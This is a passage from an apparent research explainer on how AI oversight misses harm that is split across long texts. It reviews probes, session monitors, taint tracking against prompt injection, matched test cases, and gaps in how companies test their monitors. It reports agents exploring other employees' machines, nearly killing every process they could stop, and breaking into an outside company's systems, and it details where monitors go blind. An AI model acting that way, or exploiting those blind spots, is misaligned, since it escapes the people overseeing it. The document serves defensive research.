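Training the probe was difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations. If two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would teach the probe that the shared opening is 50% likely to be harmful. Anthropic instead gives most weight to the positions the probe scores highest for harm, so the probe isn't penalized for giving the opening a low score. Training also averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.

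In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. For those, the final score weighted the probe at 55% and a larger classifier at 45%. The combination works well partly because the two make different mistakes.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives. The paid attackers hadn't found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside that programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the final system may therefore also depend on who attacked it.

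These results are the best evidence that giving the checker more context helps in a deployed system. But a classifier can learn to recognise weapons instructions once they are assembled, because they belong to a known subject. The hospital report has no forbidden subject to recognise, even when someone reads all of it.

### OpenAI's monitor for whole sessions

After the credential incident, OpenAI built a monitor that follows an agent's entire session and looks for signs that it is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. A false alarm therefore interrupts the session without ending it.

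OpenAI tested it by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

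OpenAI published no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of cases. It notes that the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the reruns. The test covered kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about, so it is a reasonable check that the monitor addresses them but weak evidence about new ones. OpenAI says it made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

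### What length does to a checker

Most of the evidence on very long inputs concerns harm in one place. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested checkers that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They placed each request, whole, in a prompt filled with computer code to near the limit of about a million tokens. The table compares these requests with ones in short prompts.

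| Checker | Missed in short prompts | Missed in very long prompts | False alarms on very long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring ten-token stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
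| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

The averaging probe fails because harmless text dilutes the signal. Suppose each token of a 200-token request scores 5 and each of the other 899,800 tokens scores −1. The average is −0.9987, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. The probe in the second row is instead prone to false alarms, because a few harmless tokens out of 900,000 will probably score high by chance, as with alarm-if-any on a long report. The ten-token stretches are a compromise between the two, and they worked well.

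Of these probes, the whole-text checker that handled length best therefore still judges short stretches, although the model's internal state gives each stretch some context. This suits a request that appears whole somewhere in the prompt, but the test doesn't show what would happen if the request's parts were half a million tokens apart.

When language models read the full text, the results varied by model. Flash Lite missed about five times as many requests in long prompts as in short ones, while Flash and Pro did slightly better in long prompts. The long and short sets contained different requests, so these small improvements may not be due to length. All three are 2025 models, but the much newer models Martin and Roger tested also missed dangerous actions more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

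A second test, closer to split content, uses conversations in which an innocent or ambiguous discussion of computer security becomes malicious over several turns. The ten-token probe missed 26.3% of these conversations and Flash missed 13.5%. Flash also flagged 19.7% of harmless conversations that started similarly. Even in conversations far shorter than a million tokens, checkers with the whole text were worse at recognising harm that built up than harm stated outright.

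Training on long inputs helps, but Kramár and colleagues found that it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Like Anthropic, they recommend a cascade. Their probe classifies the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model, Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

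*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a widespread decline in accuracy across 26 models when the length of the documents increased from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Three large Llama models lost more than 25 percentage points. This is only indirect evidence about monitors, because finding the answer to a stated question is a different task from noticing an unstated danger.

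### Reading the original with a guide

A checker could keep the whole text but get help finding the parts that matter. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a small language model. The first reads an agent's complete record and condenses it into 16 lists of numbers. The second reads the same record with those lists attached and judges whether the record is safe. Training teaches the first copy to store whatever helps the second judge correctly.

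The condensed version works like an index, so anything it omits is still in the original. A monitor with a running memory has to select what to keep before it has read the whole session. On LongSafety, a benchmark of long conversations, a memory-based monitor's safety rate (the benchmark's own measure) fell from 78% to 55% as the context grew, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%.

Hong and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the gap might be smaller for a frontier model. The result still supports the rule, from the section on summaries, of giving the final judge the original as well as the summary. It also shows a drawback of waiting for the full record, since a guide to the complete session can be written only after the session ends.

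### When the full transcript isn't enough

Xu's experiments show a different limit. In the tests described earlier, a monitor had to judge whether an assistant's answer contained the user's own details or another customer's. Xu also embedded the answer in agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, and monitors that read the full session scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length.

Correct answers and leaks again had identical distributions, so chance was the best possible score at both 2 turns and 64, and length doesn't explain the result. A monitor can read the whole transcript and still lack the evidence, which is in a database that the transcript doesn't show.

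More evidence has to come from outside the transcript. Xu ran the same request again with the other customer's data changed. If the answer changes too, it must depend on that data. For short sessions, the average balanced accuracy of nine models was:

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One session | 50.5% |
| One session, and an instruction to imagine the second | 50.4% |
| Both sessions | 65.8% |
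| Both sessions, and a rule for comparing them | 90.0% |

Imagining the second run didn't help because the monitor usually repeated the value it had already seen. Even with both runs, the monitor failed to use much of the evidence when it didn't have the rule.

Length did matter for some monitors once they had both sessions and the rule. Xu tested seven of the nine models on sessions of 2 to 64 turns, and five of them stayed level or improved as the sessions grew. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points and fell to near chance. Their results on short sessions did not predict this drop, so a defender needs to test the actual monitor at the lengths it will handle. The sessions were artificial and the models are no longer recent, so the share of two in seven is weak evidence about monitors in use today.

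The results of using a second run also depend on what the monitors compare. When they compared only the requested detail, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks in a passing remark elsewhere in the answer. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks in remarks but flagged 75.7% of harmless sessions, because two runs rarely use the same words.

### Verdicts that arrive too late

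A reviewer can read a whole report before it is released, but an agent acts as it works. If the agent sends a confidential file at step 30 and the monitor reads the full record at step 50, even a correct verdict comes too late to stop the leak.

*StepSafe* (2026) scores monitors on whether they intervene in time. A monitor judges each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and gets no credit for prevention if it first intervenes after the last action where intervening could have stopped the harm. If a monitor flags all ten harmful sessions in a test but flags four of them too late, its recall is 100% even though 40% of the attacks succeeded.

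One solution is to judge everything so far at every step. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) does this with a model's internal states, which at any point reflect all of the earlier text and none of the later. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) instead trains the agent to choose a safe next action based on the whole session so far, including when a harmful task arrives as a series of innocent-looking requests. It removes training examples in which the harm has already happened, since no next action could prevent it.

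A step-by-step monitor has no access to later steps, so it may have to let the first pieces through. For many kinds of harm, that is acceptable as long as the monitor stops the action that combines the pieces.

### Checking at assembly

Split content usually has to be put together before it can do anything. A program has to be complete when it runs, and a credential has to be whole when another system accepts it. A defender can therefore check what is about to be run, sent or published, instead of trying to recognise every piece beforehand.

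The checker has to read the same message as the receiver, and an example from network security shows why this can be hard. Suppose two packets are labelled as containing the same four letters of a message, but one has "noon" and the other "dawn". Some computers keep the first version and some the second. If a security device reassembles the traffic differently from the receiver, it will inspect the wrong message.

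In 2001, Mark Handley, Vern Paxson and Christian Kreibich described a remedy called traffic normalisation. A device on the path to the receiver rewrites ambiguous traffic so that it has only one interpretation. For example, it might delete "dawn" and pass on only "noon". The security device and the receiver then read the same message, however the receiver would have handled the ambiguity. This requires memory for unfinished connections, which Split-Detect tried to avoid needing.

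For a document, the equivalent is to finish every insertion and cross-reference first, then check and publish that exact version. For software, it means checking the complete program that will run, not the separate changes that went into it. Both steps ensure that the checker reads what will actually be published or run, though it may still fail to understand it.

A defender can also limit what the assembled material can do. The hospital could fit each lift with a lock that stays on until an independent inspector files a brake certificate. The loophole between chunks 12 and 87 would then fail even if every reviewer had missed it, because the lock doesn't depend on the wording of the report. But the lock must apply to any lift that carries people, because a lock that applies only to lifts in "passenger service" would have the same loophole.

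### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow tracking applies such limits to data. Software attaches a label to each piece of data that records its source, and anything made from several pieces gets all of their labels. If L(x) is the set of labels on x, then

L(x combined with y) = L(x) ∪ L(y).

Suppose an office lets an assistant email a list of staff names, or a list of salaries without names, but not the two together. If each list is labeled, a table that combines them carries both labels, and a rule can block the email without anyone reading it. This works well for content that is harmful only in combination, although somebody has to decide in advance which combinations to forbid.

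A 2025 design called CaMeL, by Debenedetti and other researchers, uses this idea to protect AI agents from instructions hidden in web pages and emails. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted material but can't take any action. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each action. Hidden text may corrupt a value, but it can't add a step to the program.

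Labels become less useful when a language model reads all the data at once. Anything it writes might depend on anything it has read, so a cautious system puts every label on every output. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness in FIDES, an earlier tracker that treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as strong evidence that data moved along it. In the paper's 400 test scenarios, FIDES flagged 108 of the 200 in which untrusted content affected the action and 106 of the 200 in which it didn't.

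Their own system, NeuroTaint, looks for evidence that the content itself reached the agent's action. It records each source and keeps that record when an agent stores data in one session and retrieves it in another. When the agent takes a sensitive action, NeuroTaint checks the action against the sources, first for matching text and then for similar meaning. It also compares short passages separately, because averaging over a long page can hide a match with one paragraph.

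A source can influence an action without any of its content appearing in the action, as when an email persuades an agent to send an ordinary file to a new address. For these cases, NeuroTaint replaces the source with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have acted. This method caught 37 of 40 such cases, although a similar imagined second run failed in Xu's tests. NeuroTaint probably did better because its model could read the source it was judging, whereas Xu's transcripts contained no clue about the other customer's data.

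Overall, NeuroTaint caught 187 of the 200 real flows and wrongly flagged 16 of the 200 others. Most of the flows it missed had been reworded several times or had passed through stored memory, so they no longer closely resembled the source. Cai and colleagues designed the test around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint looks for, and the two trackers scored about the same on two older benchmarks that measured unsafe actions.

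Removing one source at a time also misses cases where either of two emails would have been enough to cause the action. The action still happens when one is removed, so the test flags neither. Removing all the untrusted sources at once would reveal the influence, but not which email was responsible.

NeuroTaint runs after the agent has finished, so it can be used to explain harm but not to prevent it. It also doesn't decide whether a flow is harmful. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios, it approved all 16 false alarms and still blocked 179 of the real flows. Tracking had already narrowed the search, so the model had much less to judge.

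Tracking helps less when an AI system wrote the whole report. Every page of the hospital report has the same author and would carry the same label, so the labels can't single out chunks 12 and 87. CaMeL likewise depends on the model that writes the program being trustworthy. If that model has a harmful goal, the only protection left is the limits on its actions.

### When the pieces combine in a reader's mind

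Some harm consists of a reader forming a false belief, so it never passes through a machine that could stop it. The reordered story about the bakery leads a reader to conclude that the baker's resignation caused the bread shortage, without any program running or any data going where it shouldn't.

The last chance to check such a text is just before publication, and the checker has to consider what readers will infer as well as what the text states. A model could read the complete text, list what an ordinary reader would conclude from it, and check those conclusions against the evidence. The list would include "The shop sold no bread because the baker left", even though the story never states it. This method depends on the model drawing the same inferences as readers, because it won't check a conclusion it doesn't think of.

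Readers may also combine a report with other material, such as last month's newspaper or a second report from the same author that a different team reviewed. No checker can read everything the report's readers will have read. If the belief leads to an action, such as opening a lift to the public, a defender can still put a check on the action. If the harm is the belief itself, correcting it afterwards may be the only remedy.

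## How can piecewise oversight be tested before it is trusted?

Each defence described so far catches some kinds of split content and misses others, so a defender needs to find out what a pipeline misses before relying on it. A test set in which the harm is always visible in one place can't show which split content gets through. A checker may also pass such a test by using a signal other than harm, as the length-only classifier did on R-Judge.

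### Building matched cases

A better test uses texts that differ only in how their parts relate. Suppose the hospital has two categories of lift that are not yet in full use, "trial operation" and "reduced service". Page 12 exempts one category from brake tests, and page 87 opens one category to visitors while the other stays empty. This gives four reports:

| Report | Page 12 exempts lifts in | Page 87 lets visitors ride lifts in | Whole report |
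|---|---|---|---|
| A | trial operation | trial operation | Harmful |
| B | trial operation | reduced service | Harmless |
| C | reduced service | trial operation | Harmless |
| D | reduced service | reduced service | Harmful |

Each version of each page appears in one harmful report and one harmless one, so no checker can beat chance by reading single pages. If testers reword the pages for variety and a checker that reads one page at a time then beats chance, the rewording has introduced a clue.

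A checker could still pass the test by flagging every report in which the two pages use the same term. The test therefore also needs harmless reports in which the pages share a term. For example, page 12 might exempt lifts in trial operation from a rule about the colour of their doors.

These reports test definitions. The other kinds of dependence need their own matched cases:

- For conjunction, the wedding plan can put the quartet and the lawnmower each at three or at five o'clock. Only the plans in which the times coincide are bad.
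- For order, both texts contain the same chunks in a different sequence.
- For accumulation, the same forty items go into a suitcase with a 23-kilogram limit or a 32-kilogram one. Some suitcases with the lower limit should be light enough to pass, or the limit itself becomes a clue.
- For omission, one desert guide warns that the route has no water, and its twin has a sentence of the same length about the scenery.

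The same person or model should write both texts in a pair. Before using the cases, testers can train a simple classifier on length and word counts. If the classifier separates harmful from harmless texts, the cases need more work.

### Varying the distance

Testers should also place the related passages next to each other, then 5, 20 and 75 pages apart, keeping the total length the same. If detection drops sharply once the passages no longer fit in one window, the checker is reading too little text at once. A gradual decline suggests instead that the checker has both passages but fails to connect them.

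Harmless text can affect a checker differently depending on where it is placed. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested two versions of a monitor for AI agents on 20 hard cases, three times each. One version gave its verdict at once, while the other reasoned in writing first. The table shows the share of cases each version flagged.

| Harmless text added | Verdict at once | Reasoning first |
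|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 87% |
| 200,000 tokens before the case | 68% | 63% |
| 200,000 tokens before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |

Anthropic considers the last row less like its real setup, where the monitor runs many times during one transcript. On a different set of cases, the reasoning monitor flagged 87% whether 200,000 or 400,000 harmless tokens came first. So a defender can't assume that a result at one length or position holds at another. These tests added text around the harmful material, but a test of split content has to put text between the harmful parts.

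### Scoring the chunks and the whole

A checker can have a high average score on chunks and still miss every report whose harm is split across pages. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful reports of 100 pages each. Ninety contain one plainly harmful page, and ten resemble the hospital report, with two pages that are harmful only together. A local checker flags the 90 plainly harmful pages and nothing else. Even if the testers label both pages of each split pair as harmful, the checker is right about 9,980 of the 10,000 pages, or 99.8%. Its recall is 90% across all the reports but zero on the ten split ones.

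Testers should therefore report recall and false-positive rates for whole texts, separately for each kind of dependence between passages and each distance between them. They can also score matched pairs of harmful and harmless texts, giving credit only if the checker flags the harmful text and passes the harmless one. A checker that always gives both texts the same verdict then scores 0%, and one that flips a coin for each text scores 25% on average. The checker should also name the passages that together cause the harm, because it might flag a harmful text for the wrong reason.

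To find out where a pipeline fails, testers can give the checker only the two related pages, 12 and 87, then the whole report, and finally run the complete pipeline. If the checker misses the loophole in those two pages, it can't recognize the problem, and wider windows won't help. If it finds the loophole there but misses it in the whole report, it needs help locating the pages. If only the complete pipeline fails, the fault lies in the chunking, the summaries or the aggregation rule.

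Tests need harmless versions of the harmful cases as much as the harmful cases themselves. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an early-stage AI system for an audit procedure 220 times on 120 bundles of documents, some containing errors planted in a controlled way. Their monitors produced more than 10,000 findings, which could have been mistaken for successful detection, but the results for bundles with planted errors were indistinguishable from those for clean bundles. The researchers attribute this to faults in how the system's parts fitted together, which hid any signal from the planted errors.

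The monitors' findings also depended on how much they compared. Those that looked within a single run found only minor, repetitive faults, whereas 24% of the findings from monitors that compared runs were critical. This evidence comes from one artificial test of an unfinished system, but the researchers could not have discovered the problem without the clean bundles.

### How AI companies test their monitors

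Frontier AI companies use AI agents for internal work, including safety research and training other models. In offline monitoring, separate models read transcripts of the agents' actions afterwards and flag suspicious activity for human reviewers. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by Jørgensen and Homewood at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how companies measure whether this works. Jørgensen and Homewood knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about it.

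Both companies use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned system might take. Testers know these transcripts are harmful, so they can measure recall, which they can't do with real traffic because nobody knows how many harmful sessions it contains.

GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring from what it has published. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches everything that employees independently flagged, which means little if employees notice only obvious cases. The study recommends that companies:

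1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long detection takes after an attack;
5. make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

Evidence from Anthropic's pipeline supports the concern about later filters. Its second stage discards 95% of the flags from the main monitor. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, four reached the end of the pipeline. In real use, the monitor flagged two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline. Anthropic also updates the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall, and had not tested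 the pipeline from end to end on adversarially generated transcripts.

Coverage figures can also mislead. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that OpenAI reported leaving less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored. But its monitors of models' written reasoning didn't run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026. Investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, so even a flawless review of them would have missed some of the evidence.

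A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, refers to an incident during Anthropic's own evaluations in April 2026 that went undetected for roughly three months. This may be partly because Anthropic's automated offline monitoring didn't cover most evaluations that April. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

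The recommendation about realism is the hardest to satisfy. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of 500 transcripts that a language model wrote from scenarios specifying a task and a misaligned goal. Another model judged whether the transcripts looked realistic, and the process repeated until they passed. The pipeline also recorded where the evidence of misalignment occurred. The transcripts contain convincing details, such as errors and recoveries, but the misaligned actions are blatant, such as sabotaging research, and a local checker could probably catch many of them from a single passage.

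For split content, testers would also have to record which passages are harmful only together and confirm that each looks harmless alone. Having a language model judge the test cases realistic isn't enough, since real attacks may differ in ways that neither the generator nor the judge considered. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data to improve a monitor in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. Developers who do this should take their final test data from a different process, or the monitor may score well by recognising patterns specific to the generator. Rerunning past incidents, as OpenAI did with its session monitor, gives more realistic cases but covers only known failures.

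Charnock and colleagues recommend giving independent evaluators the same access as employees so they can test the live pipeline. They want this to be continuous because monitoring systems change quickly and results go out of date.

### What a test with no misses proves

Suppose a checker catches all 50 harmful cases in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of 50 catches in a row is (1 − m)^50. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, so its upper limit is the value of m that makes this chance 2.5%:

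m = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.071.

The true miss rate could therefore still be about 7%. The same calculation for other numbers of tests gives:

| Tests without a miss | Upper limit of the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 368 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

If the 50 tests cover five kinds of dependence equally, each kind has only ten tests, and its miss rate could be as high as 31%. The formula also assumes the tests are independent, so fifty cases made by rewording five originals may provide little more evidence than five cases, for which the limit is 52%. The same exact method shows that Anthropic's result of four transcripts out of five is compatible with a true rate from 28% to over 99%.

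These limits apply only to cases drawn from the same source as the test, so they don't cover an author who looks for the checker's weakest point. Anthropic's monitors flagged at least 92% of one set of synthetic transcripts, but almost none of the attempts that used an outside tester's best strategy.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In a million sessions, it flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of its 10,079 alarms, about 0.8%, are correct.

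Now add a second review that behaves like Anthropic's small test, discarding 95% of the flags but keeping four-fifths of the harmful sessions.

| | After the monitor | After the second review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions still flagged | 80 | 64 |
| Harmless sessions still flagged | 9,999 | 440 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.8% | 12.7% |
| Recall | 80% | 64% |

A person who reads the remaining alarms finds a real case about once in every eight, instead of once in 126, but the review misses another 16 harmful sessions. The test results are compatible with the review keeping as few as 28% of the harmful sessions. At that rate, 4.5% of the remaining alarms would be correct and overall recall would fall to 23%.

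The 20 harmful sessions that never reach the second review might all be ones whose harm is split across chunks, and the 80% recall figure alone wouldn't show this.

### Matching defences to dependences

One checker that reads the whole text can in principle detect all five kinds of dependence, but it may miss the connection between passages. Overlapping windows help with any kind if the related passages are close together. The table lists more targeted defences and how much reading each requires, relative to reading a 100-page text once.

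| Dependence | Defence | Reading cost | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Read planned groups of ten pages in which every two pages meet | 19× | Harm that needs three or more pages |
| Conjunction of known kinds of data | Track where data came from and block forbidden combinations | None for the text | Combinations that nobody listed |
| Order | List the events and compare their order with a source | 1×, plus the source | False causes implied by a true order |
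| Definition | Collect definitions and exemptions, then reread every page with the list attached | 2×, plus the list each time | One thing under two names |
| Accumulation | Keep a running total | 1× | Quantities that nobody tracks, or pieces that the monitor can't link |
| Omission | Check the whole text against a list of required facts | 1×, plus the list | Facts missing from the list |

The hospital report belongs in the definition row. On the first pass, the checker adds the exemption on page 12 to the list. On the second pass, it reads page 87 with the list attached, so it sees both clauses together. If the list takes up half a page, the two passes require reading 100 and 150 pages, for a total of 250, compared with 1,900 for the planned groups.

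Testers can measure the remaining blind spot by rewriting the four matched reports so that the two pages use different names for the same lifts. They can also move the pages further apart. Distance shouldn't affect this defence, because the checker gets the same list with every page. A drop in detection would therefore suggest that the checker loses track of entries or that the software omits some. The hospital can rely on the brake-certificate lock from the previous section for the cases that still get through.
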